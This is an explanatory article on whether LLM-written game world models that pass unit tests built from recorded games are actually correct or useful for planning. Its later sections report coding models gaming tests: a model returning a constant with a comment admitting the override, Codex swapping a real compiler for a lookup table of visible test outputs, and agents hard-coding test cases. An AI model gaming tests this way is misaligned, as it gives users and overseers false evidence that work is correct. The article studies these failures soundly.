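# What passing unit tests guarantees about a world model written as code by an LLM, and what it does not

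## Code world models and the tests they are asked to pass

A code world model is a computer program that predicts how an environment, most often a game, responds to an action. A large language model (LLM) writes the program from a description of the rules and a few recorded games. A planner, an ordinary search algorithm, then runs the program thousands of times to see where different moves lead, and uses the results to choose its move. The program normally has to pass an acceptance test before the planner uses it. Developers run it on situations from the recorded games and check that every output matches what really happened.

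A world model can pass all its unit tests and still leave the planner that uses it playing badly. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case for Hand of war, a card game invented by the researchers so that no LLM could know it from its training data. Two players split a deck of sixteen cards, jacks to aces, and hold three at a time. Each plays one card, and the higher card captures both. On a tie, each player discards a card face down and plays another, and the higher new card captures the whole lot. When the cards run out, the player who has captured more wins. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs for this game from the rules and five recorded games, and the programs passed every test drawn from those five games. A planner using them then played against an opponent that moved at random. The planner won 33% of its games and lost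 57% when it moved first, and won 33% and lost 62% when it moved second.

The paper does not isolate the cause, but the fault probably lies in the programs, not the planner. With a different batch of Gemini's programs for the same game, the same planner beat the random opponent comfortably (61 wins to 24 when moving first). When the opponent was Gemini choosing cards directly, 50 of the planner's 118 losses were forfeits, meaning the planner crashed or tried an illegal move. Hand of war was the only one of the study's ten games in which the planner did worse than Gemini playing directly.

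### How a planner uses a model

The card game Hand of war illustrates the basic terms. A state is a full description of the game at one moment: both hands, the order of the cards still to come, the captured piles, and whose turn it is. An action is a move, such as playing a king. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of one game. Each player sees only part of the state, called the player's observation. The rest, including the opponent's hand, is the hidden state. Games with hidden states are called imperfect-information games. Chess is not one of them, since both players see the whole board.

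*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as an account of how an AI's environment works that lets the AI simulate the effects of an action before taking it. A unit test is a small automatic check that passes if the code returns the expected output for a given input and fails otherwise. For a card game, the input might be a recorded state and the card played, and the expected output would be the next recorded state.

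The planner in most of this work is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations from the present state, one simulated game at a time. Each simulation moves down the tree, choosing at every step a move that has either done well on average or been tried only a few times. When it reaches a state not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds that state and estimates its value, typically by playing random moves for both sides until the game ends. It then uses the result to update the average for every move on the path. After a fixed number of simulations (1,000 per move for Lehrach and colleagues), the planner makes a real move, often the one it has tried most. All the simulations run inside the code world model, so a mistake in the program can affect the averages, and feedback from the real game can't correct it until after the planner has moved.

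When cards are hidden, the search no longer has a single known state to start from, so information-set MCTS starts each simulation from a guess. Lehrach and colleagues illustrate this with a poker game that has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. A player who holds the king knows that the opponent has the queen or the jack. One simulation assumes the queen, and another may assume the jack. The search keeps one set of averages for all the states that the player cannot tell apart (together they form an information set), because the player has to choose the same move in all of them. The search therefore depends on the quality of the guesses as well as on the rules, and if every guess were the queen, it would not account for the jack.

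### What the program contains

A code world model is a bundle of functions, each of which answers one kind of question from the planner.

| Function | What it returns | In Hand of war |
|---|---|---|
| Transition function | The next state, for a given state and action | The piles and hands after somebody plays a card |
| Legal-action function | The actions that the rules allow in a state | The cards that the player to move may play |
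| Current-player function | Whose turn it is, or that the game is over | Player 0, player 1, chance, or the end |
| Reward function | What each player gains or loses | The result, once the piles are final |
| Observation function | What a given player can see of a state | That player's hand and the cards already revealed |
| Inference function | A guess at the hidden state, or at the hidden past moves, from what one player has seen and done | A possible deal that fits the player's own cards |
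| Value function (optional) | An estimate of how good a state is for a player | How promising an unfinished game looks |

The functions for the rules contain no randomness. Shuffles, deals and dice rolls are actions of an extra player called chance, so the same state and action always give the same next state. The inference function does use randomness, because it samples among possibilities.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) divides the program slightly differently. It uses a separate function to report whether a game has ended, and its inference function returns every hidden state compatible with the player's observations, where the one in Lehrach and colleagues returns a single sample. A test can compare the full list with the true list, but it can only check whether a single sample is possible. The value function is harder still to test, and a perfect test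 score leaves it largely unexamined, because only finished games have a true answer to compare it with. Lehrach and colleagues therefore have the LLM write several value functions and keep the one that wins a tournament.

### Where the method came from

This line of work began in 2024. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) built an agent that writes a Python program to model its surroundings and repairs it as new experience comes in. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent built its program over the first 50 actions, and the LLM use cost about $15. The program had to reproduce every recorded transition and reward, and it had to imply that some sequence of actions leads to the goal. The second condition is deliberately optimistic, to make the agent explore.

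Dainese, Merler and colleagues, in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, independently proposed much the same idea that year and named it "code world model". They worked from data collected in advance, in most cases ten trajectories per environment, across 18 standard environments. They preferred code to an LLM that predicts each next state itself partly because the programs ran four to six orders of magnitude faster. Their method for writing the programs, GIF-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore drafts of the program rather than to choose moves in a game. At each step, the LLM adds lines, improves predictions or fixes bugs.

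Both systems dealt with a single agent in a deterministic, fully visible world. Lehrach and colleagues dropped those restrictions in October 2025 in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, which later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They added opponents, chance and hidden information, and tested the result on ten games, four of them new. In what they call open-deck learning, the record of play includes the hidden states, while in closed-deck learning the LLM gets only one player's observations and actions. POMDP Coder, a system from Aidan Curtis and colleagues the same year, also handled hidden information, but it relied on seeing the hidden states in hindsight. The Hand of war programs that beat the random opponent 61 to 24 came from closed-deck learning, even though the LLM had less information there. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the freedom to choose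 a simpler representation of the state helped.

Meta's "CWM" (2025), despite the name, is something else, a neural model trained to predict what code does.

### Four claims about a program that passes

When people say that a program "works" because it has passed its tests, they can mean at least four different things. A game much smaller than any in these papers is enough to show how these differ. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players get one card each, and the third card stays face down. The first player looks at their own card and either folds, losing one chip, or shows. If they show, the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other, except that the jack beats the king. The second player makes no decisions.

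Suppose that the description given to the LLM omits the exception, and that the record consists of five games played at random, in none of which a jack met a king on a show. About 40 per cent of such records contain no such meeting. The LLM writes a program in which the king always wins. The program agrees with every recorded case, which is what consistency means. Dainese and colleagues call a program "correctly synthesized" when it reproduces all the transitions in the data. That is a reasonable working definition, but "correctly" is misleading, because a program can meet it and still have a rule wrong, as this one does.

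From here on, "correct" means that a program agrees with the true environment on every input that play can reach. The program with the invincible king is incorrect because two of the six possible deals set a jack against a king. If the record is accurate, a correct program is also consistent, but consistency does not guarantee correctness.

Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) concludes that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Its example is a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> products, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years, so a tester can only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) says that with random samples "only the most obvious blunders will show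 up". Recorded games are very often random samples.

Tests can prove a program correct when there are few enough cases to try them all. The three-card game has six deals and two choices, so twelve checks cover every case. Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 moves in an LLM-written tic-tac-toe program and found no error in anything a planner would use. Most games anyone would want a planner for have too many cases to check this way.

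The claim about support concerns the inference function. The support of a probability distribution is the set of possibilities with a probability above zero, so the claim is that every guess could be true, given what the player has seen and done. For a player with the king, "jack" and "queen" are both in the support and "king" is not. A guess can be possible while the rules are wrong: the program that omits the exception may still guess the opponent's card flawlessly. The rules can also be right while the guesses are impossible, if the inference function deals the opponent the very king that the player is holding. Nor does support amount to consistency. A program that pays three chips for a show instead of two contradicts the record at the first recorded show, and its guesses about cards are none the worse for it. (When Lehrach and colleagues argue from passed tests to support, they mean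 possible under the program's own rules, which need not be the true ones.)

A planner's user wants the program to be adequate for planning, meaning that the planner does as well with it as it would with the true rules. In the three-card game, the true rules make showing worth zero chips on average whatever the card, so the right policy is always to show, and the player breaks even. If the program omits the exception, showing a jack appears certain to lose two chips. The planner therefore folds every jack, losing one chip each time, and loses a third of a chip per game on average.

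Suppose instead that the exception is restored, so that the rules are correct everywhere, and that the inference function returns "queen" whenever the player does not hold the queen, and "jack" otherwise. A planner holding the jack then simulates only games against the queen, folds again, and loses the same third of a chip. The program is consistent with the record, its guesses lie within the support and its rules are correct, but it still fails at its purpose. Lehrach and colleagues print a sample program with similarly one-sided guesses. It is an inference function for Bargaining, a game in which two players divide goods whose value to the other side is private, and it always returns 3, 3 and 4 as the opponent's values for the three kinds of goods.

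A program can also be adequate without being correct. If the program that pays three chips for a show included the exception and guessed both possible cards equally often, it would get the payoff of every show wrong but still lead the planner to exactly the right moves. An error matters only if it changes a decision, and a count of passed tests does not measure that. Test scores and playing strength can also differ in real systems. In a chess-like game, Aguilar Martín found that planners using LLM-written programs with perfect test scores lost systematically to the same kind of planner using the true rules. In Kuhn poker, which is close to the three-card game above, planners using programs with perfect scores on the rules played evenly against planners using the true rules.

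## Turning recorded games into unit tests and revising the code until they pass

The value of a perfect test score depends on where the tests came from. Lehrach and colleagues use a script to make all of them from recorded games. An agent that moves at random first plays the new game to the end five times, and the system records the state, observations, legal actions and rewards at every step. The LLM then receives the rules in ordinary English, a few sample tests and a list of the functions to write, in the format of OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games. It returns a program, which the system runs on every recorded step.

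Each recorded step, or transition, makes one test. The program passes if it returns the recorded next state, observations, rewards and legal actions without crashing. The share of tests it passes is its transition accuracy. If no program has reached 1.0, the LLM gets a program back along with a failed test and writes a revision. This refinement goes on until some program scores 1.0 or the system has used up its budget, which is 500 attempts. (For games with hidden cards the suite also tests the inference function, and closed-deck learning leaves out every check that needs a hidden state.)

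The test suites are fairly small. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), Carter Wendelken, one of the paper's authors, said from memory that each record was 50 steps long, or possibly 100. Five such records make 250 to 500 transition tests. A game of tic-tac-toe lasts five to nine moves, so five games cover at most 45 of the 16,167 possible moves that Aguilar Martín counted.

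### One tic-tac-toe move as a test

The test below is reconstructed from the function signatures and the finished tic-tac-toe program that Lehrach and colleagues include in their paper. In the recorded move, x takes the top right corner, which completes the top row and wins the game.

```python
before = {'board': ['x', 'x', None, 'o', 'o', None, None, None, None],
          'current_player_mark': 'x'}
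after  = {'board': ['x', 'x', 'x', 'o', 'o', None, None, None, None],
          'current_player_mark': None}

self.assertEqual(get_current_player(before), 0)
self.assertEqual(sorted(get_legal_actions(before)),
                 ['x(0,2)', 'x(1,2)', 'x(2,0)', 'x(2,1)', 'x(2,2)'])
result = apply_action(before, 'x(0,2)')
self.assertEqual(result, after)
self.assertEqual(get_current_player(result), -4)
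self.assertEqual(get_rewards(result), [1.0, -1.0])
self.assertEqual(get_legal_actions(result), [])
self.assertEqual(get_observations(result), [after, after])
```

`before` and `after` hold the two recorded states, with the nine squares listed row by row. Each `assertEqual` line compares a value the program returns with the record, and the test fails if they differ. Before the move, it should be player 0's turn (x), and the legal actions should be the five empty squares. The call to `apply_action` runs the transition function on the recorded move, and its result should match `after` exactly, with a third x in the top row and nobody left to move. `get_current_player` should now return −4, OpenSpiel's code for a finished game. The winner should get 1 and the loser −1, no legal actions should remain, and both players should see the whole board. A crash in any of these calls also fails the test,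 so no line checks for crashes.

Suppose a draft program ends the game only when the board is full. It would put the x in the right place but give the turn to o. The test would fail at the comparison with `after`, and Python's error message would show `'o'` where the record has `None`. The LLM gets this message as a comment above the test, and in a case like this the message comes close to showing what is wrong.

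Each test checks one transition and passes or fails as a whole, so the score is the share of transitions the program predicts correctly, not the share of rules it gets right. If the five recorded games each last seven moves and end in a win, the suite has 35 tests. A program that never rewards the winner fails only the last test of each game, so it scores 30 out of 35, or 86%, even though it leaves out the object of the game.

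### Choosing which draft to revise

Lehrach and colleagues tried two ways of organising the revisions. One is a single long conversation in which the system adds the error from a newly failed test, the LLM answers with a new program, and this repeats until every test passes. The LLM has access to all its earlier attempts, but a bad early decision also stays in the chat.

The alternative, tree search, keeps the drafts so the system can return to any of them. Each request to the LLM is a fresh prompt containing one draft, the instructions and a failed test, and the system adds the reply to the tree as a child of that draft. The system has to decide which draft to work on next. The highest-scoring draft is not always the best choice, because a draft can pass 90% of its tests but represent the game in a way that makes the remaining 10% very hard to fix.

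Tang, Hu and colleagues proposed REx, the rule that Lehrach and colleagues use for this choice, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2024). (Hao Tang also led the work on WorldCoder, which uses REx to write its world models.) REx treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler with a limited number of pulls and several machines with unknown odds has to divide the pulls between the machine that looks best so far and machines that have hardly been tried. In REx, each draft is a machine and each request for a revision is a pull. The reward is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.

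Thompson sampling is a standard way of playing such machines. For every draft, the algorithm holds a probability distribution over the draft's unknown chance of paying out. It draws one random number from each distribution and revises the draft with the highest draw. Promising drafts usually win, but a draft with few attempts behind it has a wide distribution and sometimes wins too. REx uses the Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters that work roughly like counts of successes and failures. For a draft that passes a share *h* of its tests and has already had *N* unsuccessful revisions, the distribution is

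Beta(1 + *C* × *h*, 1 + *C* × (1 − *h*) + *N*)

and its average is (1 + *C* × *h*) / (2 + *C* + *N*). (The REx paper prints 2*C* in the denominator, which does not follow from its own parameters.) The constant *C* sets how much weight the pass rate gets.

Lehrach and colleagues set *C* to 5. A new draft that passes 90% of its tests then starts with an average of 5.5/7, or 0.79, and one that passes half of them starts with 0.5. After four failed attempts to fix the better draft, its average falls to 5.5/11, or 0.5, and the search is equally likely to pick either draft to revise next. With *C* at 20, the value that worked well across the REx experiments, the better draft's average takes 16 failures to fall to 0.5. The search uses these averages only to compare drafts. As an estimate of the chance that the next revision will pass every test, 0.79 may be far too high.

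Another setting in Lehrach and colleagues' search may make errors in rare rules harder to fix. The search revises a program further only if the program gains at least one percentage point in score. Read literally, this would rule out building on a revision that fixed a rule appearing in two or three tests out of 500, unless the fix made all the tests pass.

The average number of LLM calls, shown in the table, varies greatly between games. In generalized tic-tac-toe, the goal is to get four in a row on a 6×6 board. Generalized chess uses invented pieces on a 5×5 board, and Leduc poker uses a six-card deck. In Quadranto, two players try to catch each other on a grid, each knowing only roughly where the other is.

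| Game | Conversation | Tree search | Tree search, closed deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Connect four | 3.2 | 2.0 | – |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 2.4 | 2.4 | – |
| Generalized chess | 4.2 | 5.2 | – |
| Backgammon | 13.2 | 16.8 | – |
| Leduc poker | – | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| Quadranto | – | 6.0 | 99.0 |
| Bargaining | – | 23.0 | 88.2 |
| Hand of war | – | 144.0 | 338.2 |
| Gin rummy | – | 500.0 | 500.0 |

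The code for gin rummy never reached a full score, even with the whole budget. Most of the 144 calls for Hand of war probably went into the inference function, since a version that guesses the hidden state directly, instead of the past moves that led to it, needed only 28.

Over the five games where Lehrach and colleagues tried both methods, conversation averaged 5.0 calls and tree search 5.7, which doesn't support their claim that tree search needs fewer. Both methods always reached a full score on the recorded games. They chose tree search for the harder games because it can backtrack, which is a sensible reason, but they give no conversation figures for those games. Other evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who found that REx typically needed between 1.5 and 5 times fewer calls than simpler search strategies on programming contests, visual puzzles and a software verification task.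 It needed no fewer calls on the easiest contest problems, and when many calls were allowed, it solved only modestly more problems in total.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) suggests why a plain conversation might do so well. It argues that an LLM that is shown its failures already behaves roughly like a Thompson sampler, because its training data include software histories in which failed attempts precede a working solution. The evidence for this is indirect. Newer search methods use more than the pass rate. For example, CodeTriage, the system in *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026), learns to rank proposed edits by what they would change in the code.

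### Choices about the record and the feedback

Random play takes little compute, needs no skill at the game and can be used before any program exists, but it seldom reaches the positions that good players reach. The WorldCoder agent of Tang and colleagues collects most of its data by following its own plans. It explores at random for at least its first ten actions, and afterwards acts at random only 5% of the time. If the program is wrong about something a plan depends on, the plan fails and the failure becomes a new case that the program has to predict correctly.

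The WorldCoder paper proves that an agent of this sort reaches its goal within *D* × (*K* + 1) actions. *D* is the longest of the shortest routes between any two states. *K*, a measure of how many surprises are possible in the world, is the size of the largest set of observations such that, for each one, some candidate program fits all the others but gets that one wrong. The proof assumes a deterministic world, a perfect planner, a set of candidates that includes the true rules, and programs that both fit the data and imply that the goal is reachable. Card games against an opponent don't meet those conditions. The test suite also keeps growing while the agent is already using the program, which is a problem for anyone who wants an acceptance test.

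Real play may be slow or expensive, and the LLM can get most of the rules from the text, so there is a case for recording only five games. But a rule that comes up in one random game out of a hundred has a 95% chance of being absent from five games, and a 37% chance of being absent even from a hundred. Lehrach and colleagues used 100 recorded games for their hidden-information programs in a side experiment, where they trained a neural network to play inside the program.

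Another option is to select the unusual steps for the LLM's prompt. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, wrote world models for four Atari games, in which most recorded steps just show something moving. They score each step and fill the prompt mainly with the highest-scoring ones. The score adds up changes in objects and in the relations between them, such as contact, plus a bonus for explicit game events. An object appearing or vanishing counts for more than ordinary movement. They call this an entropy score, although it is a weighted count. For the maze game Montezuma's Revenge, they also make sure the selection includes rare interactions, such as those with ropes and conveyor belts.

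This makes good use of a limited prompt, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as interesting. Scoring also cannot select events that never occurred in the recorded play. The resulting program for Montezuma's Revenge predicted the player's position far better than an earlier method did. That result does not show how much the scoring helped, because the LLM also received a file describing the walls, the objects and the controls.

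Developers also choose how much failure information to give the LLM. Lehrach and colleagues put five tests of each type in the opening prompt and, under tree search, one failed test of each type in each revision prompt. REx likewise picks one failed test at random, so two revisions of the same draft may respond to different mistakes. Brief feedback keeps the LLM focused on one problem, but makes it more likely that a fix will work for the one example and break something else. The full test suite will catch the new error if the recorded games cover it.

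Some evidence suggests that showing an LLM its failures can be worse than having it start again. The blog post *Fresh Beats Focused* (2026) reports an experiment by Jha in which an LLM either rewrote the statement that test coverage data marked as suspect, or wrote a whole new solution with no information about the failure. The fresh attempts did clearly better and used far fewer tokens. However, the experiment used general code, and its targeted repair was much narrower than rewriting a function after seeing a failed test. WorldCoder gives a reason to expect refinement to work better for world models, which tend to have many corner cases and little intricate logic, so an LLM can add one case at a time. But when Dong and colleagues tried feeding failures back, the gains varied so much between LLMs that they used a single round of writing instead and chose among the candidates by their accuracy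 on held-out recorded steps.

### What a full score leaves open

The system keeps generating programs, possibly hundreds, until one passes every test or the budget runs out, so any program it returns before then has a score of 1.0. The tests are therefore training data. The LLM reads some of them, and the rest influence the program through the pass rate, which determines which drafts are kept. Lehrach and colleagues call this score training accuracy and measure accuracy on new games separately.

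Bargaining shows how much of a program can come from the recorded games. The "rules" that the LLM received for this game are general advice on haggling, such as starting with an anchor and being patient. The finished program has three kinds of goods, private values and a limit on turns, none of which are in those rules, plus a long hard-coded list of possible deals. The LLM must have got these from the recorded games or from what it already knew about OpenSpiel, and the list of deals looks copied from the recorded games.

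The unit tests check some parts of the program weakly or not at all. A test built from one recorded die roll can check what follows from the roll, but not how often each number should come up. For the value function, the tests check only that it returns a number and that it agrees with the program's own reward function in a finished game. The LLM never refines its value functions. A tournament played inside the code world model chooses among them, so if the program has a rule wrong, the chosen function is the one that plays best under the wrong rule. Value functions improved play only in generalized tic-tac-toe and Bargaining, so Lehrach and colleagues used them only there.

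The system also uses a tournament to discard bad programs for games with hidden information. Five programs, each with its own planner, play each other, and one stands in for the real game. The system rejects any program whose planner falls behind the best by more than 10% of the range of payoffs. This can expose a program that crashes or plays badly, but if all five programs misread the same rule, the tournament doesn't catch the mistake.

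## What a pass shows about the transition function

A program can get a full score without containing any rules of the game. The program below stores every recorded step in a table and looks up the answer.

```python
TABLE = {}
for state, action, next_state in recorded_steps:
    TABLE[str(state), action] = next_state

def apply_action(state, action):
    return TABLE.get((str(state), action), state)
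```

A program can pass every test by looking up the recorded transitions. For a state and action in the record, its `apply_action` returns the recorded next state, and for anything else it returns the state unchanged. The other rule functions can work the same way. A record of five tic-tac-toe games contains at most five different opening moves, so for at least four of the nine possible openings, the program leaves the board empty.

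Anyone who read this code would reject it for planning, but it gets the same score as a correct program, so the score alone gives no reason to prefer the correct one. A pass does prove that the program returns the right answer for each recorded input. Since neither the program nor the rules involve chance, it will also be right whenever one of those inputs comes up again.

### Which programs agree with the record

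Tang and colleagues state the requirement formally for WorldCoder. Each recorded step is a tuple (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*, *c*, *d*). Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward, *s′* the next state and *c* the agent's goal, while *d* records whether the episode ended there. A program consists of a transition function *T* and a reward function *R*. It agrees with the record *D* if, for every step in *D*,

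*T*(*s*, *a*) = *s′* and *R*(*c*)(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = (*r*, *d*).

The formula puts no condition on steps outside *D*, so many programs satisfy it. If the record is accurate, these include both the true rules and the lookup table, and any program that fails a test is wrong. New recorded steps can rule out programs but never add any, so a pass shows only that a program has not yet been ruled out.

The set of transition functions that pass the tests is usually enormous. Five games of tic-tac-toe leave at least 16,122 possible moves untested. Even if a program could give only two answers for each of these, the right one and one particular wrong one, there would be 2<sup>16,122</sup> ways to answer them all, a number with 4,854 digits. All of these are compatible with a full score, but only one is right for every untested move.

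In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), coding agents write models of unfamiliar puzzle games, replay their recorded actions in those models, and compare the results with what they observed. Rodionov treats a match as evidence that a model is consistent with those observations, not that it is correct in other situations.

WorldCoder's optimistic constraint, that some sequence of actions must lead to a reward, also narrows the set of passing programs, but it selects programs that make the agent explore, and these may not be correct. A lookup table can meet the constraint by returning "goal reached, reward 1" for every action the agent hasn't tried yet. An agent planning with that table would try one of those actions, find no reward, add the result to the table and try another.

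### Rules that never came up

Aguilar Martín proves a result about a single missing rule. If two programs are identical except that one lacks the rule, they can give different answers only on steps where the rule applies. If it applies on none of the recorded steps, the two programs give the same answers on all of them.

1. On every recorded step, the two programs return the same output.
2. Transition accuracy is the share of recorded steps on which the output matches the record, so it is the same for both programs.
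3. The same holds for any other score that depends only on the programs' outputs on those steps, such as the probability that each program assigns to the record.
4. No such score can rank one program above the other. A reason to prefer one has to come from the text of the rules or from a prior, meaning a preference that someone (or some LLM) already had before seeing the record.

The mathematics is nearly trivial, but the result applies to every possible learner. A human programmer with the same record and no rulebook would have no advantage over an LLM. In the three-card game, where the jack beats the king, a program with that exception and a program without it get the same score if the record contains no showdown between those two cards.

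Suppose the rules text does mention the exception and the LLM writes it into the program. If a jack never meets a king in the recorded games, the pass is no evidence that this part of the code is correct. We can still have some confidence in it because the text mentions the exception and LLMs usually translate such sentences correctly. But the program would still pass if that branch contained a mistake, such as paying the winner one chip instead of two. It would also pass if the LLM had added a rule from a similar game, provided the rule never applied in the recorded games.

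In Aguilar Martín's experiments with the chess-like game on a 5×5 board, the tests detected a missing rule only when it had affected a recorded game. One version of the game has a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 programs from rules that left the tiebreak out, each with its own record of random games. In ten of the records, the tiebreak had decided at least one game, and none of those ten programs reached a full score. In the other ten it had decided none, and nine of those programs passed, while the tenth got ordinary moves wrong. All 20 programs written from the complete rules passed. The rarer a rule is, the less likely the record is to contain it, so the tests are less likely to detect that it is missing.

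### When passing does prove correctness

If the tests cover every input that play can reach, a program that passes them all is correct. Aguilar Martín verified the tic-tac-toe program this way. The check starts from the empty board and applies every legal move under the true rules, then every legal move in each resulting position, and so on until no new positions appear. It compares the program with the true rules on the legal moves in unfinished positions, the result of each move, whether the game is over, and who won. There were no mismatches.

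Even an exhaustive check proves correctness only for the questions it includes. This one found 880 errors of a kind it had set aside. For finished games, the program listed the empty squares as legal moves instead of returning an empty list. Tic-tac-toe has exactly 880 finished positions with a square still empty, so the program was wrong in every one. These errors don't matter for planning, because a planner checks whether the game is over before it requests moves. But the program would have failed a test like the tic-tac-toe one in the previous section, which requires an empty list after a win.

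The computation needed for exhaustive checking grows quickly with the size of the game. Trike is an abstract board game in which players place discs and move a shared pawn around a triangular board. With six cells to a side, it has more than three million reachable positions. The check also needs a trusted implementation of the rules that can compute the result of any move from any position. Recorded games alone don't provide this. A developer who has such an implementation could often plan with it directly, unless the real environment is slow or expensive to run, in which case a verified copy is worth having.

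A much smaller test suite can also prove correctness if the developer knows some of the rules in advance. In the three-card game, suppose the developer knows that a fold loses one chip, that a show always moves two chips, and that the winner of a show depends only on which two cards the players hold. There are three pairs of cards, and either card in a pair could be the winner, so there are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 candidate programs. Three tests, one recorded show for each pair, rule out all seven incorrect programs, while an exhaustive check takes twelve tests.

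The general argument assumes that the true rules are among the candidates and that every wrong candidate fails at least one test. A candidate that passes every test must then be correct. When there are *n* candidates that all behave differently, *n* − 1 tests are always enough, one to eliminate each wrong candidate, and a well-chosen test can eliminate several at once. By the same reasoning, two points determine a curve if it is already known to be a straight line.

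The developer can check the second premise without knowing the true rules by confirming a stronger condition, that any two candidates disagree on at least one test. The tests then single out the right candidate, whichever it is. This doesn't check the first premise, because passing the tests doesn't show that the true rules were among the candidates.

Passing unit tests does not by itself prove that a transition function an LLM writes in ordinary Python is correct. For any reachable input that the tests don't cover, an `if` statement added to a correct program can make it return a wrong answer for that input and still pass every test. As long as the LLM could have written such a program, a test suite can prove correctness only if it covers every reachable input.

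WorldCoder's guarantee depends on the same restriction. Tang and colleagues prove a bound on the number of actions the agent takes, and this bound grows with *K*, their measure of how many surprises are possible. With the eight candidates above, *K* is 3. If the candidates include lookup tables, *K* is the number of possible inputs, because a table can be right about all of them except one. The theorem is still true, but its bound is then no better than trying every action in every state.

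Reading the program can help a developer judge whether a passed test is evidence about untested cases, which the test score doesn't show. In a Connect Four program, a passed test in one column is decent evidence about the other six if one line of code handles all seven in the same way, but not if the code treats each column separately.

### Why most passing programs are more than lookup tables

WorldCoder's program for Sokoban also worked on levels with more boxes, where a table of the 50 recorded steps would have been useless. Tang and colleagues then added teleportation gates that stop working while a box blocks them. The agent learned to model these too, although they aren't in the version of Sokoban that the LLM would have seen in its training data.

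The amount of feedback in Lehrach and colleagues' system also suggests that their programs contain general rules. Their programs for generalized chess needed so few revisions that the LLM would have been shown only about ten tests before its program passed the whole suite. If the suite had a few hundred tests, nearly all the correct answers were for cases the LLM had never been shown, so the program must have computed them. The argument is weaker for Hand of war, which took 144 LLM calls, and it doesn't apply to rules that are missing from the record.

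Most of the generality comes from the written rules. The recorded games were good for rejecting wrong programs but poor for working out the rules. Aguilar Martín tried three unusual games with and without the rules text, making five attempts at each with 40 recorded games. With the rules, GPT-5.4 mini passed on all five attempts at generalized tic-tac-toe and on four of five at both the chess-like game and Trike. Without them, it passed twice at generalized tic-tac-toe and never at the other two. Five attempts is a small number, but the pattern is clear enough.

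For well-known games, the LLM may not need the text either. Its programs for tic-tac-toe and connect four passed at the first attempt, and Aguilar Martín thinks they were almost certainly recalled from training data. Recall can supply correct rules when the game is the familiar one, but it can also mislead. When asked directly about Trike, GPT-5.4 replied that it didn't reliably know the rules, but when asked to write the program without them, it confidently produced wrong rules. Those programs failed the tests because the mistakes affected ordinary moves. If a familiar game had one change to a rule that seldom applies, the LLM might recall the standard rule, and the incorrect program would probably pass.

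The third influence is a preference for short code. A lookup table grows with every recorded step, while a program of general rules stays about the same length, so the rules are shorter once the record is long enough. Rodionov tested a practical version of this preference on 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. A controller periodically prompted the coding agent to replace special cases in its world model with shared rules. Agents with these prompts scored higher than agents without them in all but the weakest of four combinations of model and reasoning effort. This is modest support, since each combination had one run per game and the score measured how efficiently the agent played, not how accurate its world model was.

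I would not lean on shortness for rare rules, though.

Leaving out a rule nearly always makes a program shorter, so when two programs both fit the record, a preference for shorter code favours the one that omits the rule. Short code can also pass the tests without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives an example from a small model trained by reinforcement learning, which was asked to write a function returning the largest number smaller than *n* that divides *n*. The visible tests used 3 and 7, both prime, so the right answer was 1 each time. The model's function returns 1 for every input, which is at least as short as any honest solution. The model did this deliberately, as it added a comment saying that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass.

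### How often LLMs write code for the visible tests

Lookup tables do turn up in practice. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time and hidden tests that combined features. When the task was to write a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, and it would also have kept the table if it had selected for shorter code.

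Such blatant cases were rare in the study. More often, an agent wrote code that handled each feature correctly but couldn't combine them. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't use columns from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues call any gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking". That term is too broad, because an honest programmer can leave the same bug. The distinction matters less for a world model, because a program that handles captures and promotions separately but fails when a capture is also a promotion is wrong whether or not the agent was trying to game the tests.

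Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) counted hard-coded answers more strictly in *EvilGenie*. They gave three coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and access to the file of test cases. On the 145 problems with clear statements, Codex hard-coded test cases in 0.7% of its solutions, Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%, and Google's Gemini CLI in none. On the other nine, the tests either accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded test cases on four of these (44%), Claude Code on three (33%) and Gemini CLI on two (22%). The difference is large, though the second group is very small, and it makes sense because storing the expected answers may be the only way to pass when no general rule in the description leads to them.

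When an LLM writes a world model from incomplete rules, the recorded games may include one decided by a tiebreak that the rules don't mention. The LLM then has to work out the missing rule, fail the test, or add a special case for that one position. The special case gets the full score and hides the evidence that the rules were incomplete.

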